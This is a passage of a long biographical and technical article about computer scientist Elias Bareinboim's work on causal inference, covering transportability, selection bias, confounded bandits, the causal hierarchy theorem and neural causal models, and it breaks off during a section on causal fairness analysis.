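# Elias Bareinboim: career and work in causal artificial intelligence

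## From Rio de Janeiro to a doctorate with Judea Pearl

Elias Bareinboim is a computer scientist at Columbia University who works on causal inference, the study of what people can conclude about cause and effect from data and stated assumptions. He trained in Rio de Janeiro and at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and now directs Columbia's Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

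The earliest entry in Bareinboim's CV is his role as co-founder and chief technology officer of Linux Solutions, a Brazilian company, from 1999 to 2004 (Bareinboim, 2025). He received his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, both in 2007. His thesis, supervised by Valmir Barbosa, was on scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have many links and most have very few. They published a paper from it in *Physical Review E* the next year, and the Brazilian Computer Society placed the thesis in the top ten of a national contest. Nothing he published in these years has causation in its title.

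Sources differ on when he moved to the United States. According to Boston Global Forum's *What AI still can't do* (2020), a partial repost of an MIT Technology Review article, he left Brazil in 2008, drawn by the idea of giving computers causal reasoning. His CV lists a software job in Brazil from February to August 2008, a UCLA doctoral fellowship dated 2008, an internship at Google in California in the summer of 2009, and work in Judea Pearl's laboratory at UCLA from the fall of 2009.

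Pearl had been at UCLA since 1970. In the early 1980s he was among the researchers who moved artificial intelligence from rule-based expert systems to Bayesian networks. As Pearl (2016) describes these networks in *Engines of Evidence*, an expert supplies small pieces of probabilistic knowledge, for example about a disease and its symptoms, and the computer combines them to revise its probabilities as evidence comes in. He later turned from reasoning about evidence to reasoning about the effects of actions. He received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for 2011. Bareinboim was his research assistant for five years and a postdoctoral scholar for one more, until the summer of 2015. Pearl is an author of 14 of the 15 publications Bareinboim lists for 2011 to 2014.

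### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is seeing, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, which can be checked in sales records. The next is doing, such as what will happen if the shop doubles the price. Past sales are a poor guide here, because the price may have risen before for reasons that also changed what customers wanted. The highest is imagining, or counterfactual reasoning, such as what Joe, who left college after two years, would earn now had he finished. No experiment can answer that, because nobody can observe the same person both leaving and finishing college. Pearl holds that data from one level, however many, cannot by themselves answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim later helped turn this claim into a theorem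 at Columbia.

To climb a level, then, a researcher has to add assumptions. Pearl writes them down as a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of others and of unobserved background factors. Take a drug X, recovery Y, and the patient's sex Z, and suppose that sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers:

z = f(u₁)
x = g(z, u₂)
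y = h(x, z, u₃)

The u terms are the background factors. The researcher doesn't need to know the functions f, g and h, and assumes only which variables enter which equation. A causal diagram shows these assumptions by drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions, because each one rules out a direct influence.

Sex is a confounder in this model, a common cause of treatment and outcome. If women take the drug more often and are also more likely to recover with or without it, people who take the drug will do better than people who don't, even if it has no effect. A doctor wants to know the effect of an intervention, written do(x), which means setting X to a value from outside, as an experimenter does. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. The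 resulting probability of recovery, P(y|do(x)), generally differs from P(y|x), the recovery rate among people who happened to take the drug.

Can anyone compute the first from data of the second kind? This is the problem of identification. A causal quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also agree on that quantity. In the drug example it is, and the recipe is

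P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

One finds the recovery rate of drug-takers separately for women and men, then averages the two rates, weighting each by that sex's share of the whole population. This method cannot be used if nobody recorded sex. For harder diagrams, Pearl had published the do-calculus in 1995, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do() to try to eliminate the do(). In 2006 two pairs of researchers proved that if the rules cannot eliminate it, no formula exists without further assumptions. Bareinboim's doctoral work sought the same kind of guarantee for a different problem.

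### When a trial's result holds elsewhere

A randomized trial removes confounding among its participants, because chance decides who receives the treatment. But trials are usually run to guide the treatment of other people, and whether the results apply to them is a question of what social scientists call external validity. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that the literature consisted mainly of "threats", or accounts of what may go wrong, and rarely gave conditions under which extrapolation is legitimate. They wrote that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private."

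In their running example, a trial in Los Angeles has tested a treatment, and a health authority in New York City wants to know what effect it would have there. New Yorkers are older on average, and researchers can only observe them, not run an experiment. Bareinboim and Pearl use "transportability" for the question of whether the effect in New York can be computed from the Los Angeles trial and the New York observations.

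They answer it with a selection diagram. One starts from the causal diagram that the two populations share and adds a square node, S, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. In the example S points at age and at nothing else. The arrow that is absent, from S to the outcome, carries most of the weight: it amounts to assuming that a 70-year-old in New York responds to the treatment just as a 70-year-old in Los Angeles does. Given that assumption, and with a star marking the target population, the effect in New York is

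P∗(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P∗(z).

The trial provides the first factor for each age group. The second factor is New York's age distribution, which comes from a census.

The derivation starts from the target effect, which is the effect given that S takes its New York value, s∗. Splitting by age turns it into the sum over z of P(y|do(x), z, s∗) times P(z|do(x), s∗). Treatment cannot change a person's age, so the second factor is P∗(z). We can drop s∗ from the first factor if, once we know a person's age and an experimenter has set the treatment, the person's city gives no further information about the outcome. A reader can check this by hand on the diagram by deleting the arrows into X and seeing whether X and Z together block every path from S to Y. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that passes this check S-admissible. The simple formula holds whenever such a set exists, the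 treatment does not affect it, and researchers have measured it in both places.

Suppose, for example, that a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the young and by 30 among the old. Half the trial population is young and half is old, so the average gain in the trial is 20 points. In the target population 80% are old, so the formula gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 points.

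Now suppose that the old patients' 30-point gain in this invented example was itself an average. Half of them also took a common second drug and gained 40 points, while the other half gained 20. Doctors in the target city never prescribe the second drug, so old people there gain only 20 points, and the true average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18. Neither study recorded the second drug, and the age-adjusted answer of 26 is further from the truth than the raw trial figure of 20. In the diagram, S now has an arrow into the second drug, which has an arrow into recovery, and adjusting for age does not block that path. If both studies had recorded the drug, the analyst could have averaged over age and drug together and got 18.

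Pearl and Bareinboim replace age in their example with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not affect the outcome, and suppose that nobody measured age. Proficiency differs between the two cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if this is because New Yorkers learn the language younger while the age distributions match, but it needs correcting if New Yorkers are older. The recorded variables can look exactly the same in both cases, so choosing between the formulas requires knowing why the populations differ, which statistics alone will not reveal.

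The correct weights also change when Z lies between treatment and outcome. The standard example is cholesterol, which a drug alters and which in turn affects heart disease. If the populations differ in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and nothing confounds the drug and cholesterol, the correct weights for the trial's effects at each cholesterol level are P∗(z|x), the distribution of cholesterol among people in the target population who take the drug. Weighting by P∗(z), as one would for age, gives the wrong answer.

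### Proving that no method can work

Pearl and Bareinboim published the first version of this theory in 2011, with a test that could show that many effects transport. When the test failed, however, an investigator could not tell whether the problem was impossible or the test was too weak. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) removed that ambiguity and gave a diagram in which the old test misses an effect that does transport.

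Their algorithm divides the diagram into clusters of variables linked by hidden common causes. For each cluster, it checks whether the S nodes are separated from the relevant variables. If they are, the experimental result carries over unchanged. If not, the algorithm tries to compute that piece from observations in the target population alone. If neither works, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible. They proved that every formula the algorithm produces is correct and that no formula exists whenever it stops without one. The second property, which is harder to prove, is called completeness.

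The smallest impossible case shows what such a proof involves. X affects Y, a hidden factor U affects both, and the populations differ in the mechanism that determines Y. Every variable is 0 or 1, U is a fair coin flip, and people choose X equal to U. D is 1 when X and U differ and 0 otherwise, while S is 0 in the trial population and 1 in the target. In the first model, Y is 1 when exactly one of D and S is 1, and in the second, Y is 1 when at least one of them is.

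In the trial population S is 0, so both models reduce to Y = D and predict the same result for every observation and experiment. In the target population people still choose X equal to U, so D is always 0 and both models predict that everyone has Y = 1. But if someone sets X to 1 in the target population, Y is 1 half the time in the first model and always in the second. No statistical method can determine which answer is right, because the models agree on all the evidence that the problem allows anyone to collect.

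The guarantee depends on the assumptions in the diagram. An analyst who adds others, for instance that the treatment's effect never depends on other variables, may be able to transport results that the algorithm rejects. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore describe their conditions as a worst-case analysis. When the algorithm rejects a result, the investigator learns that a better estimator will not help and that they need either new data or new assumptions. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), by the same pair, set out the theory at journal length.

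### Several sources, and biased samples

Real evidence seldom comes from a single trial in which the experimenter could manipulate everything. Between 2012 and 2014, Bareinboim and his co-authors relaxed these conditions one after another. They first considered cases where only some experiments were possible in the source population, then cases with several sources, and then cases with several sources and different experiments in each. Bareinboim and Pearl's *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* proved completeness for the last and most general case in 2014.

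One of their examples concerns the effect of cholesterol on heart failure. Diet comes before cholesterol in the causal order, and a biomarker lies between cholesterol and heart failure. Researchers in one place can run experiments on the biomarker, and researchers in another can run them on diet. Neither place's experiments are enough to determine the effect in the target population, but the two sets together are. The diet experiment shows how the biomarker varies with cholesterol, the biomarker experiment shows how heart failure responds to the biomarker, and the formula combines these two results. Bareinboim and Pearl also give the reverse case, in which the same two experiments are sufficient when both are run in one place but useless when run in separate places. A conventional meta-analysis, which averages the effect estimates of many studies, could not use the experiments in the first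 example because neither estimated the effect.

Selection bias differs from the transport problem because the distortion comes from how investigators collect the sample, not from natural differences between populations. Suppose a drug has no effect, and people enter a registry if they took the drug or fell ill. Everyone in the registry who did not take the drug must then be ill, so the drug appears to protect against the illness. A larger registry would only make this error look more certain. If entry depended only on taking the drug, the illness rate within each group would be correct, even if the groups were in the wrong proportions. Whether an analyst can correct for the bias therefore depends on what causes people to enter the sample, which a diagram can also show.

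Bareinboim, the computer scientist Jin Tian and Pearl worked on such repairs in a 2014 paper, "Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference". It won the Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI, one of the main artificial intelligence conferences, out of 1,406 papers by Bareinboim's count. Tian and Pearl had earlier devised the method that the transport algorithm uses to split diagrams into clusters.

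He finished his doctorate that year with the thesis "Generalizability in Causal Inference: Theory and Algorithms". UCLA gave him its Edward K. Rice award, which goes to one doctoral student in all of engineering and applied science, and the Dan David Foundation gave him a $15,000 scholarship for work in artificial intelligence. After his postdoctoral year with Pearl, he joined the faculty at Purdue University.

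In 2016, Bareinboim and Pearl summarized the UCLA work in "Causal Inference and the Data-Fusion Problem", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Data fusion is their name for combining data sets gathered under different conditions, and with different biases, to answer one causal question. Columbia Engineering called his work the first general solution to this problem when it announced his appointment in 2019. This is an employer's description, and the proofs are general in a specific sense: they cover every diagram in a stated class and leave no case undecided, but they assume that somebody has already drawn the diagram.

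### How much the analyst has to know

Pearl and Bareinboim themselves raised the obvious objection to that presupposition. Drawing a causal diagram for one population is already difficult, and they concede that a selection diagram is more demanding because the analyst must also judge, for each variable, whether the mechanism is the same in another population. An analyst who does not know has to draw an S node into every variable. The trial then contributes nothing, and any conclusions about the target population must come from data on that population alone. They also acknowledge practical problems, including measurement error, small samples and doubt about the diagram itself.

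They reply that any principled causal analysis of observational data already depends on judgements about omitted factors, and that people who avoid the formalism still make those judgements without showing them. A diagram makes the judgements visible, so colleagues can dispute them. Even with partial knowledge, they argue, the analysis shows what further knowledge would settle the question and how far the conclusion depends on what nobody knows. The two returned to the subject in the journal *Epidemiology* in March 2019, with a note on a 2017 paper by Lesko and colleagues about generalizing study results.

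The reply makes a good case for writing assumptions down, but a weaker one for the method's usefulness when little is known. In the invented trial above, an analyst who has never heard of the second drug will draw a diagram without it, pass the check and report 26 points, all while applying the theorem correctly. An analyst who suspects such a drug is better off, because the diagram then shows that the 26 depends on the two cities prescribing it equally often, which the analyst could check in prescription records.

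## Purdue, 2015–2019: the first laboratory, students and the NSF CAREER award

Bareinboim joined Purdue University in Indiana in the fall of 2015 as an assistant professor of computer science, with a courtesy appointment in statistics. He was also affiliated with Purdue's Regenstrief Center for Healthcare Engineering. By his second semester, he was teaching a graduate course on causal inference.

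Bareinboim's Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory began at Purdue, though it may have taken that name later. His CV lists him as director of a laboratory of the same name at Purdue, and in 2018 the group was issuing reports from Purdue's computer science department as the "Purdue AI Lab". The Purdue origin is easy to miss because Columbia University's *CS Welcomes Three New Faculty Members*, which announced his arrival in 2019, calls him the laboratory's director without mentioning Purdue, and the publication list on his website labels technical reports from as far back as 2015 as Columbia ones.

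In 2016 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* included Bareinboim in "AI's 10 to Watch", its biennial list of young researchers. Accounts of the honor give both 2015 and 2016 because the editor's article, *AI's 10 to Watch* (Zeng, 2016), calls it the 2015 list. Purdue's news item, Hollinger's *Prof. Bareinboim Named IEEE AI's 10 to Watch*, quotes Pearl describing data fusion as a problem he "never thought would be solved in our generation." Pearl had supervised the work and co-written most of it, so he was not a neutral judge.

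### When hidden factors influence the choice

In his doctoral research, Bareinboim worked on what analysts can conclude from completed studies. At Purdue he began to study agents, human or software, that gather data by acting and whose choices depend on unrecorded factors.

The standard setting for such problems is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several machines with unknown payout rates. It must divide its plays between trying machines out and using the one that looks best so far, ordinarily the one with the highest average payout. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015) that this machine may not be the best one to pick when a hidden factor affects both the agent's choice and the payout.

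Their example is a greedy casino with two machines. The casino has discovered that a gambler's choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Sober gamblers go to machine 1 when there is no blinking and to machine 2 when there is, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. All four situations are equally common, and the gamblers are unaware of the pattern. The machines can sense drunkenness, and the casino sets the chances of winning as follows, with the gambler's natural choice in bold:

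| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit players at random and send each to a machine at random. Each row of the table averages 30%, so the casino passes. Someone who watches people gamble sees only the bold cells, and finds that players win 15% of the time on either machine. Both figures are correct, because the inspectors measured P(y|do(x)) while the onlooker measured P(y|x).

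Both figures are the same for the two machines, so standard methods can't find the better choice. Bareinboim and colleagues tested several well-known bandit algorithms on this casino, and all of them did no better than a coin flip, however long they played. Like the inspectors, an algorithm that picks the machine itself overrides the gambler's choice, so it learns that both machines pay 30%, and further plays only confirm this.

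Yet in every column of the table, the better machine is the one the gambler doesn't want. A gambler who is drawn to machine 1 but plays machine 2 wins 50% or 40% of the time, averaging 45%, and the same is true in reverse. The gambler doesn't need to know about the blinking or the sensors, because the inclination already carries the relevant information about them.

The usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest E(Y|do(X=a)). Bareinboim and colleagues replace it with the action that has the highest

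E(Y_{X=a} | X=x),

where x is what the agent is inclined to do and Y_{X=a} is the result the agent would get by doing a. When a differs from x this is a counterfactual: how would the people who are about to play machine 1 do if they played machine 2?

With two machines, someone who has never seen the payout table can work out the answer with simple arithmetic, but needs both data sets. Half of the people the inspectors send to machine 2 wanted to play it anyway, and the onlooker's data show that such people win 15% of the time. The other half must win 45% of the time for the average to be 30%, since 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 45 = 30. With three or more machines, there are too many unknowns for this subtraction to work, so the paper proposes a different experiment. The experimenter stops each player just before the play, notes which machine the player was about to use, and then randomly assigns machines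 within each group of players who had the same one in mind. The result is still an average for people with the same inclination and doesn't describe any individual gambler.

They built the rule into Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each machine with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Their version keeps separate results for each inclination and uses the onlooker's data as its starting estimate of what happens when players follow their inclination. They simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each and counted the wins lost compared with a player who knew about the drink and the lights. Ordinary Thompson sampling lost about 150 wins per run, which matches the 15-point gap between 30% and 45% in the table. The causal version lost about 1 on average, though single runs varied widely.

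A third version of the algorithm, which used the inclination as an ordinary observed variable and ignored the onlooker's data, lost about 11. Most of the improvement therefore comes from recording the inclination, which many existing bandit algorithms could use if it were supplied. The causal analysis adds the reason for recording that particular variable and a way to avoid most of the remaining loss by using data that the other algorithms ignore. The pattern was similar with a second set of payouts, for which observation favored machine 1 and randomized play favored machine 2, but the best policy was again to go against one's inclination. The average losses were about 84 without the inclination, 13 with it, and 5 with both the inclination and the onlooker's data.

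Unlike the transport theory, this method does not require a causal diagram. It does require that the agent have an inclination that someone can read before the agent acts, and that the hidden factors influence that inclination. If they don't, observation and experiment agree, and knowing the inclination doesn't help. The payouts and the gamblers' habits also have to stay the same. A gambler who has learned to distrust his hunches must still report the original hunch, because a corrected one would no longer indicate the same hidden factors.

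The method suits cases where a person's hunch reflects things that nobody records. Software that chooses only from recorded inputs has no such hunch. In the paper's medical example, doctors give an expensive drug mostly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would recover without it. All the evidence in 2015 came from simulation. In 2019 Forney and Bareinboim extended the idea to clinical trials, where random assignment discards the information in these hunches, and proposed a design that can be added to a trial without disturbing it.

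With Sanghack Lee, a postdoctoral researcher, Bareinboim also worked on which variables an agent should set. Suppose that Z affects X, X affects Y, and a hidden factor affects both X and Y. Setting X cuts it off from the hidden factor, whose influence may have been helpful. In one of their 2018 simulations, the best action was to set Z and leave X alone, and an agent that always set both never found it. Here the agent does need the diagram to work out which combinations are worth trying.

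### Working with less than the theory requires

The transport theory assumes the causal diagram is known, but data alone usually narrow it down only to a class of diagrams that fit equally well. If X and Z are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same Y, the arrows may run from X through Y to Z or from Z through Y to X. Observation cannot distinguish these two diagrams, though changing X would change Y only in the first.

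Sometimes, though, every diagram in the class gives the same answer. Suppose A and B are each related to X and unrelated to each other, but become related among cases with the same X. Suppose also that X is related to Y, and that once we know X, neither A nor B helps to predict Y. If there is no selection bias and no influences cancel exactly, every diagram that fits this pattern has an arrow from X to Y and no confounder between them, so the effect of X on Y is P(y|x) in all of them.

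Amin Jaber, Jiji Zhang and Bareinboim studied the general form of this problem in "Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence", which won the Best Student Paper Award, out of 337 papers, at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). They published completeness results for the problem in 2019.

"General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments", by Lee, Juan Correa and Bareinboim, won the conference's Best Paper Award in 2019, out of 450 papers. A surrogate experiment manipulates something other than the cause of interest, like the diet and biomarker experiments in the earlier cholesterol example. The paper deals with any collection of such experiments.

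A 2018 paper by Correa, Jin Tian and Bareinboim followed his earlier work on biased samples and addressed how to correct for confounding and selection bias together. It received an honorable mention for the Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI, a distinction that, by Bareinboim's count, went to 2 of 3,800 papers.

Bareinboim also addressed the gap between what the theory demands and what scientists know in "Approximate Causal Inference", a project funded by a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. NSF's *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)* supports junior faculty who could become "academic role models in research and education", and the agency calls these its most prestigious awards for people at that stage. Bareinboim's award was for $499,712 and ran from April 2018 to March 2023, well into his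 time at Columbia.

According to the award's abstract (IIS-1750807, reproduced in the grant database Grantome), the theory is complete, so scientists who lack the knowledge it requires cannot simply waive its conditions, and some make their causal claims anyway. Bareinboim proposed to let analysts supply a coarser description than a full diagram, as in the work with Jaber, and to give them an approximate answer where an exact one is impossible.

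The casino example shows what an approximate answer looks like. Suppose an analyst has only the onlooker's data and wants to know how often people would win if everyone had to play machine 2. Half of them already choose it and win 15% of the time. The data don't show how the other half would do on it, so their win rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the overall rate must lie between 7.5% and 57.5%. That range is correct without any assumption about the hidden factors, but it is too wide for an inspector to determine whether the casino meets the 30% rule. Narrowing it requires more data or more assumptions, and the project aimed to describe that trade-off.

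Bareinboim stated his ambition at the start of the five-year grant, telling Purdue University that the research would provide "foundational grounding for most of the data science inferences made today". The proposal also included a platform for teaching causal inference to science and engineering students, so that they would learn what a causal claim requires as well as that association does not imply causation.

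Bareinboim also worked on a separate 2017 NSF project with Pearl and Tian, who was then at Iowa State University. The aim was for intelligent systems to learn a causal model of their surroundings and use it to decide how to act, according to Iowa State University's *Jin Tian Awarded NSF Grant for Causal Inference*. This was an early step towards what Bareinboim later called causal reinforcement learning.

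### The first students

Four doctoral students joined Bareinboim in the fall of 2016, and Yonghan Jung followed in 2018. Lee, who had co-authored one of the transport papers in 2013, arrived as a postdoctoral scholar in the spring of 2018. The posts below come from Bareinboim's CV of May 2025.

| Name | Years in the group | Main subject | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Correa | 2016–2021 | Data fusion and its algorithms | Assistant professor, Universidad Autónoma de Manizales, Colombia |
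| Daniel Kumor | 2016–2021 | Identification in linear models; learning by imitation | Researcher, Amazon |
| Amin Jaber | 2016–2022 | Identification from a class of diagrams | Researcher, Synlico |
| Junzhe Zhang | 2016–2024 | Causal reinforcement learning | Assistant professor, Syracuse University |
| Yonghan Jung | 2018–2025 | Estimating causal effects from finite data | Assistant professor, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, from fall 2025 |
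| Sanghack Lee | 2018–2021 | Combining experiments; choosing where to intervene | Assistant professor, Seoul National University |

Zhang's years include one as a postdoctoral scholar. Jung has since taken up his post at the University of Illinois, which lists him in its School of Information Sciences.

Bareinboim moved in 2019, when all five students were partway through their doctorates, and his CV does not specify which university granted each degree. At least Jung stayed enrolled at Purdue. Purdue University's *Yonghan Jung* page describes him as a doctoral candidate there during the 2024–25 hiring season, while he belonged to Bareinboim's laboratory at Columbia. Purdue University's *Elias Bareinboim* page lists Bareinboim as an adjunct assistant professor.

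## Columbia since 2019: the laboratory, its people and its research

Bareinboim joined Columbia's computer science department in July 2019 as an associate professor without tenure and received tenure in 2022, according to Columbia University's *Columbia Engineering Faculty Tenured in 2022*. His CV lists his present rank, "Associate Professor (tenured)", on the same line as his starting date, which can suggest that he had tenure from the start.

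The laboratory Bareinboim had started at Purdue grew at Columbia. In May 2025 he listed thirteen doctoral students and one postdoctoral scholar, and their papers cover much more than the transport problem he studied for his doctorate. Kasra Jalaldoust still works on that problem, now for machine-learning models applied to unfamiliar data. Mingxuan Li studies reinforcement learning, Aurghya Maiti studies game theory, and Yushu Pan edits images to show how a scene would look if one feature were different. Kevin Xia builds causal models out of neural networks, and Kai-Zhan Lee works on explanations. Three students work on causal diagrams: Adiba Ejaz on learning them from data, Hyunchai Jeong on testing them, and Tara Anand, whom George Hripcsak of biomedical informatics co-advises, on simplifying them. Hongshuo Yang and Arvind Raghavan study counterfactuals, including which ones an experiment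 can measure. Jeffrey Wu and Shreyas Havaldar arrived in the fall of 2024. The postdoctoral scholar, Inwoo Hwang, works on making models easier to interpret. In June 2026 Bareinboim's website included reports from that year by ten of the thirteen students and by Hwang.

Four earlier postdoctoral scholars have left the laboratory. Drago Plečko, who first came as a visitor in 2021 and led the work on fairness, became an assistant professor at UCLA in the fall of 2025. Bareinboim's CV of May 2025 lists the positions of the other three. Adèle Ribeiro, who worked on data fusion and its use in health research, was at Philipps-Universität Marburg in Germany. Alexis Bellot was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Adam Li, who studied how to learn causal structure from several environments at once, was a senior applied scientist at Amazon.

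Jin Tian, who co-wrote the prize-winning 2014 paper on selection bias, spent a sabbatical with the group in 2020–21. The CV lists 20 joint papers and reports by Tian and Bareinboim. Many of these, written with Yonghan Jung, concern how to estimate a causal effect once it has been identified. Identification gives a formula for the effect in terms of exact probabilities, but a researcher has to estimate those probabilities from a finite sample without letting the errors accumulate.

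### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and his student Juan Correa, with Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard of Stanford, proved a version of Pearl's claim that observational data cannot answer questions about interventions, nor interventional data questions about counterfactuals. The theorem appeared in a 2020 report, *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, and in 2022 as a chapter of a book on Pearl's work.

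One of their invented examples shows how much the answers at the three levels can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps them and harms everybody else. Doctors mostly give it to the right people because they are guided by a symptom that only resistant patients show. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. But survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

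Anyone who knows the equations can calculate all of these figures, but the theorem concerns people who don't know them. Two models are equivalent at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model equivalent to it at the lower level is also equivalent at the higher one. The lower-level data would then be enough to answer every question at the higher level. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model, no such collapse occurs.

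Two small models show the gap between seeing and doing. In the first, one fair coin decides whether a patient takes a treatment and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second there are four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
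| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both models, a quarter of patients take the treatment and recover, a quarter take it and don't, and the untreated half splits the same way. No amount of observational data can distinguish the models. But if a health authority treated everyone, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second. The treatment cures type B patients, who never choose to take it.

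A randomized trial would reveal that difference but not another one. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may affect nobody, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, so that everyone who died after taking it would have lived without it. No trial of the treatment can distinguish these two possibilities, because both predict the same results, but the difference matters to the family of a patient who died.

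"Almost every" here means that the exceptions, the models with a collapse, have zero volume in the space of possible models. For a fixed, finite set of variables with finitely many values, each point in this space represents all models with the same answers to every counterfactual question. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has probability zero of having a collapse. Such models do exist. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y always copies X, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual. The qualification is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, because Bareinboim and colleagues show that observations alone never settle every question about the effects of interventions.

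Models that have probability zero under a random draw can still occur in practice, because engineers build machines whose parts copy one another exactly. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion using topology instead of probability. They proved that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which is a set that is negligible in a topological sense.

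The theorem guarantees only that some higher-level question stays open, not that all of them do, and even an open question may have a partial answer, like the range that the onlooker in the casino could work out. Nor does it rule out causal inference from observations combined with a diagram, as stated in a footnote to the paper. Few statisticians would dispute that causal inference needs something beyond observations. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review that compares three frameworks for the subject, likewise starts from the premise that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those for studying association.

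### Why a neural network still needs a diagram

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) explains why a neural network trained on data from a system won't learn the system's causes along with its patterns, even if it has enough data and is large enough to approximate any function. Bareinboim wrote the paper with Xia, Lee and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

They defined a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which neural networks replace the unknown functions and random numbers between 0 and 1 replace the background factors. They proved that for any structural causal model with finitely many variables and values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels. But training on observations may not find that model, because it only fits a network to the observations. In the treatment example, a network that matches the first model and one that matches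 the second both reproduce the observations perfectly, and neither more observations nor extra layers would show which is right.

With a causal diagram, the network for each variable receives only the variables with arrows into it, and two networks share a random number only where the diagram marks a hidden common cause. If the diagram for the treatment example has an arrow from treatment to recovery and no hidden common cause, every model that fits the data predicts that half would recover if everyone were treated. If the diagram also has a hidden common cause, the models that fit can predict any figure from 25% to 75%, and the second model above predicts 75%. Xia and colleagues proved that the models agree exactly when the effect is identifiable from the diagram. The neural approach therefore needs the same assumptions as the do-calculus.

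Their test for agreement trains two networks with identical wiring on the same data, pushing one towards the highest value of the effect that still fits the data and the other towards the lowest. If the two values match, that value is the effect; otherwise, the effect is not identifiable. With unlimited data and perfect training, this test is always right. Real training leaves some gap between the values, so the researcher has to decide how small a gap to ignore.

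They tested the method on simulated data from eight small diagrams, four with an identifiable effect and four without. Over 3,000 rounds of training, the gap slowly closed when the effect was identifiable, but opened quickly and stayed open when it wasn't. For the four identifiable effects, they also trained an ordinary generative model without a diagram. With more samples, this model also came to match the observed data, but it got the effect right in only one diagram, where P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x).

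With a few yes-or-no variables, the do-calculus can show whether an effect is identifiable without any training, so these experiments are a proof of concept. The case for neural causal models is stronger with data like images, where nobody could evaluate the formula by counting cases. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim extended the method to counterfactuals in 2023, and Pan's work on image editing followed.

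### Splitting a gap between groups

Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim began the work on fairness at Purdue, with a 2018 paper on explaining differences in outcome between groups. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) developed it into a general framework. It opens with a well-known study of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, which found a 14% difference in admission rates in favor of men. Gender may have influenced admission decisions directly, and it may also have influenced them indirectly, through which department a student applied to, because admission rates differ between departments. Many people would accept the indirect influence, though almost nobody would accept the direct one, and one cannot tell from the 14% figure alone how much of the difference is due to each.

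US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which means using a protected attribute such as race in a decision, and disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral rule harms one group. A defendant may answer a claim of disparate impact by arguing that the rule serves a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim want to measure the effect of each causal route, so that a court or company can decide which ones it is willing to defend.

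Let X be the protected attribute, with x₀ and x₁ the two groups, Y the outcome and W the variables in between, such as choice of department. The gap P(y|x₁) − P(y|x₀) is then the sum of

direct: P(y_{x₁,W_{x₀}}|x₀) − P(y|x₀)
indirect: P(y_{x₁}|x₀) − P(y_{x₁,W_{x₀}}|x₀)
spurious: P(y|x₁) − P(y_{x₁}|x₀)

This is one of several versions of the split, and it can be read as moving from the first group to the second in three steps. The first step takes the people in group x₀ and changes the attribute as the decision-maker sees it, but leaves their departments as they were. The resulting change in outcome is the direct effect. The second step also changes their departments to what they would have been if these people had always belonged to the other group, and the further change in outcome is the indirect effect. The third step goes from these altered people to the actual members of x₁, and the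 difference between them comes from factors like age that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. The intermediate terms cancel when the three lines are added, so the sum equals the whole gap.

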